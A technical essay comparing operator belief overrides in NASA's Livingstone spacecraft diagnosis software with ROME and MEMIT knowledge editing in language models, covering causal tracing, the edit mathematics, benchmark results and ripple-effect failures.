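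This result is wrong for the misread valve because the broken sensor is still listed as working. The next time the executive opens the valve, the sensor will again report no flow. The engine will compare the same two explanations with the same failure rates and diagnose the valve as stuck again. The operator's correction, though right, would last only until the next use of the valve. To make it last, the operator would have to enter the sensor as failed too. So the operator needs to know that an entry is wrong and have some idea of why the engine got it wrong.

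### What an override cannot fix

Operators can only set modes that the model contains. If an operator had learned that a thruster valve on Deep Space 1 was leaking, the nearest mode they could have set was "unknown", because the model that flew had no mode for a leak. That model also had no component for a data recorder, so Pell and colleagues' example would have been impossible during the experiment.

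Doubt is also hard to express. An operator may have good reason to distrust the diagnosis "stuck closed" without knowing the valve's actual condition. In AGM's terms, this calls for a contraction, which removes a belief without replacing it. A message that sets a status has no obvious way to do this. Entering the "unknown" mode would declare the valve faulty, despite the name.

When the model lacks the right mode, engineers have to change the model, which takes much more work than sending a message. Bernard and colleagues write that they could not add late changes to the Deep Space 1 models because each one meant repeating a lot of tests. The mission was even more careful about code. After a timing bug stopped the first run of the experiment, the team quickly wrote a patch, but the project declined to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. The project did accept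 a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed and tested overnight. A belief override is more like the new scenario than the patch, because it changes a value that the model already allows and leaves the model and the code alone.

The operator may also be wrong. Declaring a broken device healthy is the easier mistake to recover from, because the next attempt to use the device will probably expose the error. If an operator declares a healthy device broken, the software stops using it, which leaves little evidence that it works. Pell and colleagues' rule makes recovery harder still, because only a message from the ground can return a failed device to service, so the false entry may remain until a person thinks to question it.

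A mistaken message can affect other equipment too. On Deep Space 1, the swivel mounts of the engine and of the solar panels shared one electronics board. Resetting the board to fix a communication problem with the engine's mount also temporarily interrupted control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues give this as a reason why recovery software has to consider the whole spacecraft before it acts. An operator who wrongly reported a fault in the engine's mount could trigger an unnecessary reset, even if the software chose the safest way to carry out the recovery.

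### Overrides in flight

It is hard to establish whether anyone used a belief override in space. Updating the diagnosis from the ground was a formal objective, and the original six-day scenario described by Nayak and colleagues included a test of it. The team would simulate a camera switch that was stuck on. The Remote Agent would try to turn the camera off, fail, and make a new plan that left it on. While that plan was running, the team would remove the simulated fault, and operators on the ground would tell Livingstone that the switch was fixed. The running plan included time to prepare the next one, so the planner could account for the correction without a forced replan.

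The scenario tested an update. It did not test whether an operator could correct a diagnosis that had been wrong from the start. Given the readings it received, Livingstone would have been right that the switch was stuck, and the message would have reported a repair.

In early 1999 the project asked the team not to switch the camera off, out of concern about thermal effects. The team wrote a two-day scenario in which the switch fault stayed active throughout, so the planned reason for sending the message no longer arose. The timing bug ended that run early, with about 70% of the objectives met. The six-hour scenario, with three more simulated failures, covered the rest.

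Both Nayak and colleagues and Bernard and colleagues report that the experiment met 100% of its objectives. If so, somebody must have updated the diagnosis from the ground, but neither account of the flight includes when this happened, which component it concerned or what the software did next. The team used the six-day scenario for integration and testing until March 1999, so they had probably tried the message many times on simulators. This is reasonable evidence that the message worked, but not a documented case of an operator correcting a spacecraft's mistaken belief.

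After a sensor value went missing during the flight, the diagnosis system did form a mistaken belief about the ion engine's state, which an operator could have corrected. The two accounts don't mention a correction. Bernard and colleagues instead suggest resending the sensor values at regular intervals. For lost messages this seems better than an override, because the system could then correct itself without anyone on the ground having to notice the error.

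There is even less evidence of operator overrides in Livingstone 2. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, lists the operators' procedures for the engine. They could start it and shut it down, adjust its time delays, reset a counter of test runs, fetch and delete its logs, run checkout tests and load a new model. The list has no procedure for setting a component's mode. To clear a diagnosed fault before the next test, the team restarted the engine.

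A restart removes every conclusion, including the unwanted one. This was acceptable on Earth Observing One because the engine only monitored the satellite. Hayden and colleagues left connecting its diagnoses to the satellite's planner for future work, so a wrong diagnosis could not keep an instrument out of use. An override matters much more when other software acts on the diagnosis, as it did on Deep Space 1.

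The case for overrides therefore rests mainly on the design and on how the engine is known to compute a diagnosis. The flight record adds little beyond the report that the objective was met.

### Six properties of an override

In Pell and colleagues' design, a belief override has six properties. Most of them come from how the engine stores and computes its diagnosis, so the message can be very simple.

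1. An operator can address the belief. The operator names the component and gives its new mode.

2. The engine computes the consequences. The operator doesn't have to list everything that follows from a working valve, although the misread valve shows the limit of this. If the engine has dropped the alternative in which the sensor was broken, it may need another message to get there.

3. Unrelated beliefs stay put. A correction affects other entries only through the constraints and the evidence that connect them. Freeing a valve gives the engine no reason to change its diagnosis of the camera switch. Restarting the whole engine does not have this property.

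4. Later evidence can overturn the correction. A mode that an operator has set is defeasible, like a mode that the engine has inferred. Hayden and colleagues report a test of the inferred kind, in which an instrument's cover did not register as open. Livingstone 2 kept two explanations, a failed position sensor and a cover stuck partway. Later the cover closed on command and a second sensor confirmed it, so the engine ruled out the stuck cover. Evidence can only do this if it arrives, and a device that the software has stopped using may not supply any.

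5. Belief is separate from policy. An operator can keep a healthy valve out of use without having to claim that it is broken, or permit the use of a device that the engine lists as failed. The diagnosis stays an honest record of what the system holds to be true, and the engine can go on reasoning from it.

6. An operator can read back the result. The Remote Agent sent the independent variables of its diagnosis to Earth, and a second copy of the engine on the ground worked out the rest. The Stanley display also kept a history of every change of state, so an operator could check which entries had changed after a message. The radio link was a weak point. Most of the telemetry reported changes, so understanding one packet could depend on having received the earlier ones, and another display, which tracked the progress of plans, drew some false conclusions when packets went missing. The value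 stored on board was still definite, even when the picture on the ground was wrong.

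## What ROME and MEMIT change in a network

A request to edit a language model looks much like an operator's message to Livingstone. It is a fact triple with a new object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Paris). With no variable to set, an editing program has to compute a change to the weights that will make the model answer "Paris". (The Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers often test editing methods on false facts, because a model is unlikely to have picked those up in training.)

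ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits one fact at a time in a neural network. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once, followed later that year. Many newer methods build on these two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, calls ROME and MEMIT "classic".

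### Choosing a layer

ROME rewrites part of a single layer, so somebody has to choose which one. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, an experiment that spoils the network's input and then repairs one activation at a time to see which repairs bring the answer back. It runs the same prompt three times, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the program saves every activation. The model gives "Seattle" a high probability.
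2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again, but at one token and one layer it puts back the activation it saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The program repeats the restored run for every token and every layer.

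Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2019. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points at that token and attention only 1.6.

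"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a subject's name and output the subject's properties, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of these middle layers could store any fact. If so, the exact choice of layer would not matter. This would help because the traces of MLP layers restore about ten neighbouring layers at once, so they can only identify a region.

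### The layer as a store of keys and values

In the MLP formula m = W_out · σ(W_in · h), ROME leaves W_in alone and changes W_out, which is simply W from here on. If k stands for σ(W_in · h), the formula becomes

m = Wk

Meng and colleagues interpret this as a lookup. The vector k is a key, which encodes the subject at the last token of "Space Needle", and the vector m is the value that the layer returns for it. Under this interpretation, training has set W to minimize the total squared error between Wk and the right value across all the keys the layer handles. This is a simplification, since nobody trained the network on that objective, but it makes the problem solvable with ordinary algebra. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, W has about ten million entries.

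To insert a new fact, ROME needs a key, a value and some information about the other keys.

The key k* represents the subject. The program generates 50 short random texts, puts each in front of "Space Needle", runs the network on each result and averages the keys at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the words before the name.

The value v* is an output that would make the network give the new object. The program replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector z and adjusts z step by step to minimize

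−log P("Paris" after the prompt, given z) + D(predictions after "Space Needle is a" with z, the same predictions without z)

The first term shrinks as "Paris" becomes more probable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the second term penalizes any z that would stop the network from predicting that the Space Needle is a tower. The program averages the first term over random opening texts, as it did for the key. It has not changed any weights yet.

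The matrix C describes the other keys. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are all the layer's keys and Kᵀ is the transpose of K. Nobody has a list of those keys, so the program estimates C by running a sample of Wikipedia text through the network.

ROME then looks for the table W' that returns exactly v* for the key k* and otherwise disturbs the stored values as little as possible. The solution is

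W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Λ is a column of numbers proportional to the gap between the wanted output v* and the present output Wk*. The other factor, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, is a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a table whose rows are all multiples of the same row. Such a table has rank one, hence the method's name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how an investigator can use this property to work out which layer somebody has edited.

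Multiplying W' by k* confirms that the edit works. The denominator of Λ cancels and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. For any other key k, the result is

W'k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The edit adds the same vector to the layer's output for every key, multiplied by a number s that depends on the key. For the edited key, s is 1. For other keys, s may be small, but it is 0 only if the key is orthogonal to C⁻¹k*.

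### An edit in two dimensions

Keys with two entries are enough to show the effect, though real keys have thousands. Let W and C both be the identity table, which returns any vector unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited key, k*, used to return (1, 0) and now returns (0, 1), as intended. An unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), used to return itself but now returns (0, 1.4), because it overlaps with k* by 0.6 and so receives 0.6 of the shift. The key (0, 1) does not overlap with k*, so its value stays the same.

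The purpose of C is to protect the keys that the layer uses most. Suppose the sample text contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the key (0.6, 0.8) nine times. C then has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the same edit gives a different result:

| Key | Value before | Value after, C = identity | Value after, (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
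| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The common key now barely moves, but the rare key (0, 1), which was safe before, moves a long way because the change has only two dimensions to go into. A real layer has many more dimensions, so most unrelated keys should shift very little, but how much each one shifts still depends on its overlap with the edited key and on how often similar keys appear in Wikipedia. Unlike an override in Livingstone, a ROME edit can change a fact whose only connection to the edited one is a similar key.

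### Many facts at once

ROME's condition that W'k* must equal v* exactly suits a single fact. To add thousands, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues relaxed it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the paper that introduced MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, both methods try to preserve the old associations while adding new ones, but where ROME requires an exact match, MEMIT treats a miss on a new fact as one more squared error to keep small. The table that minimizes all the errors together, old and new, is W + Δ, with

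Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K₁ is the key of one new fact, and the matching column of R is the difference between the desired and current outputs for that key. C₀ again summarizes the old keys, multiplied by a weight λ (typically 15,000) that sets how much they count relative to the new ones.

In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ as the identity, the edited key (1, 0) returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target, and the unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.3, 1.1). The correction and the side effect are both half as large as with ROME.

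MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by spreading the edit over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights. For each fact, the program first computes the vector h at layer 8 that would make the network give the new object. It then updates layer 3 to close a sixth of the distance between the present vector and that target. This change alters the input to every later layer, so the program runs the network again before updating layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining distance. It continues this way up to layer 8, which it updates to close all the distance that remains.

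### The original results

To test ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts with reworded prompts and with questions about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still correct. Both papers used it. The table gives the share of cases in which the edited model ranked the intended object above the other one:

| Method and model | Edits | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects (before editing) |
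|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 7,500, one at a time | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% (78.1%) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 2,000, one at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% (83.0%) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 10,000 together | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% (81.6%) |

The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on the new fact. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning also reached 100% on the edited prompt, but it left only 40.4% of the neighbouring answers right, and only 10.3% in GPT-J. ROME was the first method in these tests to do well on all three measures.

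The test is lenient, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's top answer. A stricter test of MEMIT used 10,000 true facts and counted only the top answer. GPT-J got 26.4% right before editing and 96.7% afterwards. The edits took about seven and a half hours in total.

ROME, applied to the same 10,000 facts one after another, reached only 21.0%. A programming error probably caused some of that failure. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that the published code did not match the published formula. The formula uses the averaged key k* throughout, but the code used the key of the bare prompt in some places, including one half of the denominator of Λ. Using two different keys allows the denominator, which is otherwise always positive, to come close to zero. Dividing by it then produces an enormous update, which would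 explain why some single edits had left a model repeating one word. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, correcting the code raised the combined CounterFact score from 57.5 to 80.2 out of 100.

### Does tracing find the right place?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a network stores its facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues tried editing GPT-2 XL at many layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at the last token of the subject's name and around layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified.

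This evidence is averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing with editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and then edited each one at several layers. If a fact is stored where the trace is strongest, an edit should work best there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME could change many facts at layer 6 even though their traces were strongest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

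One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But the results were much the same when edits were scored on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when the tests used another model and another set of facts. Further tests covered erasing and reinforcing facts, where knowing the location ought to help. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in any of these variants.

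Later work has mostly supported them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer of three models, the largest with 12 billion weights. Using one fixed layer per model and dataset worked nearly as well as using the best layer for each fact, but tracing often did not identify that fixed layer. On a set of biographical facts, editing GPT-2 XL at the best fixed layer gave 83% accuracy, compared with 69% at the layer identified by tracing.

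*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), however, found that in models that process speech, edits were better at the layers and words with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects correlated strongly with edit success in one model (0.98) but only weakly in the other (0.33).

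Tracing averaged over many facts therefore seems a reasonable way to find a region to try editing, and researchers still use it this way, as in *Moir* (2026). But it is a poor guide to where an individual fact is. A successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in the edited layer either, because edits to other layers also succeed. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that a strong enough change in one can override the others. If so, the old fact may still be in the network after the edit.

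### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old facts by trying to restore them. They edited facts from CounterFact in GPT-2 XL and two newer models, Llama 3.2 with three billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with seven billion. Then they trained a mask, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited table W'. The mask sets a weight to zero wherever it has a zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

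For ROME, one mask per model was trained on 3,000 edits, each with its own W'. The training rewarded a mask for making the old object more probable than the new one and for keeping the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. It penalized masks that removed more than a tenth of the weights. If each edit depended on a different set of weights, no single mask could undo all the edits.

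In GPT-2 XL, the mask reversed 83% of the edits it was trained on and 82% of 1,700 other edits. Without the mask, the old object was more probable than the new one in only 0.2% of cases. Across the three models and both editing methods, the masks reversed 82–90% of the training edits and 68–82% of the test edits. For MEMIT, a mask on one of the edited layers was enough. On ten kinds of relation absent from the training, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

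The mask was trained without the original answers for the test edits, so those answers must have come from the network. This is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT often suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. Suppression also fits the mathematics, since ROME adds a term to one weight matrix and leaves every other layer unchanged.

Holmov and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, and attention in later layers passed on far more of this signal than usual, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess. With the mask left in place, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98% to 38%.

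The conclusion that the old facts survive is better supported than the account of how edits suppress them. The mask sets whole weights to zero, so it removes their original values along with the changes made by the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the masked weights had changed only about a tenth as much as the average. The experiment therefore shows that the old answer comes back when part of the edited layer stops working, but not that those weights carry the edit. New edits made with the mask were compared with edits made without any mask, so removing any tenth of the layer might cause some of the drop to 38%. More than a third of new edits still worked with the mask, so the masked weights can't be strictly necessary.

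Overattention is also easier to see in GPT-2 XL than in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the edited answer was 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answer before the edit. In Llama, the edited answer averaged only 0.0002, a weak signal, though still eight times the original answer's probability before the edit.

"Reversed" is also a lenient measure, since it means only that the model ranks the old object above the new one. By a stricter measure, the masked model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60–78% of test cases. The mask can also reveal what an unknown edit replaced only if somebody first trains it on edits whose original answers are known.

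### What the edit has set

ROME's key comes from the tokens of the subject's name, so the edit should take effect when those tokens appear and have less effect when they don't. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests of this, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit to what cheese is made from, the model gave the new answer for "cheese" but the old one for "fromage", the French word. Some other cheeses changed too, depending on the prompt. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed the tower in Rome whenever a prompt named it. But when asked for the famous tower in Paris, it still answered "Eiffel Tower". Researchers study this kind of failure under the name "ripple effects".

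CounterFact's high scores for reworded prompts are consistent with this, because those prompts leave the subject's name unchanged. The wording around the name can matter as well. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added a simple negation to the test questions, and all nine editing methods it examined failed on all four datasets. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, attribute the limit to the order in which ordinary language models process text. Such a model computes the key at the subject's last token before it reaches the words that follow, so the key can't depend on them.

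A ROME edit sets how a layer responds to a kind of input, whereas an operator's message to Livingstone sets a variable. After the edit, when the text produces a key close enough to k*, the layer returns something close to v*.

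## Whether the consequences of an edited fact change with it

If ROME edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the model's answers about which country the tower is in and what currency its ticket office takes should change too. The reworded prompts in CounterFact don't test this, because they only test the edited fact in different words. A ripple failure occurs when an edited model gives the new fact but keeps old answers that contradict it.

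### What ought to follow from an edit

Counting ripple failures requires first deciding which answers should change after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is much harder than editing researchers usually assume. Editing a model is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have worked on belief revision for decades without agreeing on how it should be done.

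The consequences of an edit can be hard to test because a new fact may fit several possible worlds. Suppose a model is edited so that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from some third country, so a test of Obama's nationality has no single correct answer. Simple denials raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could live anywhere else.

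What follows from a fact also depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about whether all ravens are black. If every raven seen so far has been black, and the only object left unseen turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is almost no evidence for that conclusion. Two reasoners with different background beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions from one observation without either making a mistake. A tester would have to find out a network's other beliefs before calling its conclusion irrational, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had done so.

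Edits also arrive without context. The request "the Space Needle is in London" has no source and doesn't specify whether the tower was moved there or was always there. A photograph of Seattle from 1970 should still show the tower if somebody moved it last year, but not if it was always in London. An operator's message about a valve similarly left open whether the valve had been repaired or misread.

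In most other respects a diagnosis engine avoids these problems, because engineers have built the answers into its model. When the evidence in the five-component circuit left more than one possible world, the engine could still assign each one a probability. Its background beliefs are failure rates that the engineers entered.

The comparison is therefore partly unfair to networks. Livingstone had to get the consequences right for 57 components, while a language model has to answer questions about anything. Researchers also test networks on edits that have no counterpart in diagnosis, such as changing what the moon is made of to cheese. Nobody knows whether a good reasoner would then conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. No operator could send Livingstone a message like that, because its model would have no mode for it.

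Many consequences of an edited fact are undisputed. If Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, he is also the brother of Johnny's daughter, Lily-Rose. It is fair to expect a corrected network to get these consequences right, and most tests cover only these.

### An artificial world with known answers

Other consequences are only probable. Someone who turns out to have studied architecture is more likely to be an architect. To know exactly how much more likely, Hase and colleagues made up a world and trained a small model on it from scratch. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that a person's school affects their likely occupation and their place of birth affects their citizenship. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, with some deliberate noise. The model, a transformer with 83 million weights, memorized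 more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

The standard of comparison is a Bayesian reasoner that counts the same sentences. It works out a person's occupation from the schools they may have attended:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

where the sum runs over all the schools. An edit counts as a large batch of new reports that the person went to a different school. This moves p(school) to the new school, and the probabilities of the occupations move with it.

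One test edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. With that school, her most likely occupation should change from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new school but did not change her occupation to match.

This was typical. When an edit changed the reasoner's answer to the dependent question, the edited model got the edited fact right 100% of the time and the dependent fact right 1% of the time. Before the edits, it had answered 97% of those dependent questions correctly. Averaged over all the test edits, its accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 93% to 76%, presumably because most edits did not call for a new dependent answer.

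The experiment used LoRA rather than ROME to edit the model. LoRA trains a small table and adds it to an existing one. At rank one, the added table has the same column-times-row form as a ROME edit, but ordinary training sets its entries. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA works about as well as ROME. They also expect that a larger model might do better, since theirs lacked some basic logical skills. For example, after the edit it did not accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true". It had handled such sentences badly before the edit too, so the edit did not cause this failure.

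The 1% also depends on a debatable standard. The training text contains sentences that state Coates's occupation, but the reasoner's formula predicts it from her school alone. A person who had read many times that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the edit to her school did not carry over to her occupation, but weaker evidence that the network's old answer was wrong.

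### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

For consequences that are certain, two sets of test questions became standard. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a collection of about 5,000 edits (the paper's own breakdown adds up to 4,000). Each edit comes with roughly 20 to 25 questions. One edit gives the singer Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the questions then cover four kinds of consequence:

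- **Logic.** Being a sibling works in both directions, so Prince is now Carminowe's sibling.
- **Edit first.** To name the profession of Prince's sibling, the model has to use the new fact and then something it knows about Carminowe.
- **Edit second.** To name a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model has to work out that the founder is Prince and then use the new fact.
- **Other names.** The new fact should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".

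Two more kinds of question check that other facts about Prince, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an older method that trains a second network to turn each correction into a local change of weights. They compared these with a very simple alternative that changes no weights and puts the new fact in front of the question, after the words "Imagine that". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for edits to well-known subjects:

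| Method and model | Logic | Edit first | Edit second | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 25.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 5.7 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 100 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 7.0 | 45.9 | 23.7 | 100 |
| ROME, LLaMA (7 billion weights) | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 |
| Fact in the prompt, LLaMA | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 |
| Fact in the prompt, GPT-3 | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 |

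These scores count only edits that took effect and questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, the editing methods failed on most questions that needed any reasoning. The same LLaMA model did far better when it could read the new fact in the prompt, so an inability to reason cannot explain all the failures. GPT-3 scored low on logic partly because it often declined to answer, as it did for about half of the questions in a sample.

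Edits to obscure subjects had higher logic scores than edits to popular ones. For ROME on GPT-J, the score was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more connected facts that need to change.

They also read 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits. The model kept the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong name or unrelated text. In most of these errors, then, the edit stopped the model from giving the old answer but did not get it to give the right one, which is not a ripple failure in the strict sense.

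RippleEdits has weaknesses as a test. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the questions about consequences appear word for word in the edit, so a model can answer them by copying. This probably explains the perfect scores for other names. Many other questions concern people so obscure that a small model never learned the second fact needed to answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* points out that filtering out such questions leaves each method with its own set, so the scores are no longer strictly comparable. In that study, the sets covered from 18 to 99 of 100 edits.

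The other test set, *MQuAKE* (2023), has questions that each chain two to four facts, at least one of them edited. One part uses invented changes and another uses real ones, such as a new head of government. With GPT-J, every editing method did much better on chains of two facts than on longer ones, and did worse when a question depended on more edits.

### Scores on newer models

Larger and newer models have not closed the gap for ROME and MEMIT. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested both on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They also tested AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that limits each change to directions that the stored knowledge does not use, and ordinary fine-tuning on questions about the edited fact. The table gives the percentage of correct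 answers for MQuAKE's invented changes:

| Method | Edited fact | Chained question | Edited fact, after reasoning | Chained question, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 11.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 23.7 | 99.3 | 27.1 |

Reasoning made the results worse for the three editing methods, even though a model that writes out its steps can turn a chained question into several simple ones. The edits mostly worked when the model answered at once, but the new fact itself usually disappeared once the model began to reason.

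Weak edits explain only part of this result. Gao and colleagues applied all the edits together, which ROME handles poorly. ROME's success also fell from 78.0% to 52.5% when they reworded the question. But AlphaEdit got 97.6% of the edited facts right and still failed more than four in five chained questions.

The consequences of an edited fact can be easier to get right when the change is real than when it is invented. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. After editing with MEMIT, the model correctly answered 7.1% of MQuAKE's chained questions about invented changes and 45.3% of those about real ones. On RippleEdits, *EchoEdit* reported only 8–9% for MEMIT, while Cohen and colleagues had reported averages of around 50% for older and smaller models. The most likely reason is that the two papers scored the test differently,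 so the lower figure is not good evidence of a decline.

Evidence on still larger models is thin. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEdit on 13 models with one billion to 123 billion weights. It tested each edited fact in both directions, as in "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has the capital Paris". As the amount of editing data grew, answers in the edited direction changed at first and then levelled off, while answers in the reverse direction kept their old content. That looks like ripple failure at every size, but the evidence is weak because many of the accuracies were between 15% and 35% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%.

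Gao and colleagues also edited the other large model in these studies, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. The studies don't include the leading commercial models, which outside researchers could not edit without access to their weights.

### Facts in different weights

A diagnosis engine recalculates its beliefs together, but training adjusts a language model's weights for "Coates studied at this school" and "Coates is a producer" as two separate pieces of text, so the second answer need not depend on the first. If the network has stored both answers, editing one can leave the other unchanged.

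Hase and colleagues add that ordinary training doesn't teach a network to revise its beliefs, because the training text is fixed and the network gets no practice at working out the consequences of a correction. A few extra training steps on one sentence are more of the same training, so it would be surprising if they led the network to revise its beliefs in this way.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measurable sign of separate storage. They used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list with one number per weight, which gives how much the probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. If two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, their gradients point in similar directions. The measure, called GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between them:

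GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(x), ∇P(y))

Here P(x) is the probability of the right answer about fact x, and ∇P(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights. The cosine between two facts' gradients should matter because a small training step η along ∇P(x) changes P(y) by about η ∇P(x) · ∇P(y), which is proportional to that cosine. When two facts rely on entirely different weights, the cosine is 0, and a small change made for one does not affect the other.

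A ROME edit is neither small nor a gradient step, so it was unclear whether GradSim would predict its effects. Qin and colleagues measured GradSim for ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL and a LLaMA 2 model with seven billion weights. The correlation between GradSim and how well a consequence followed from the edit was as high as 0.85. But their data fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, and some of the correlation may only reflect that split. They also say they have not shown that similar gradients cause the ripple effects.

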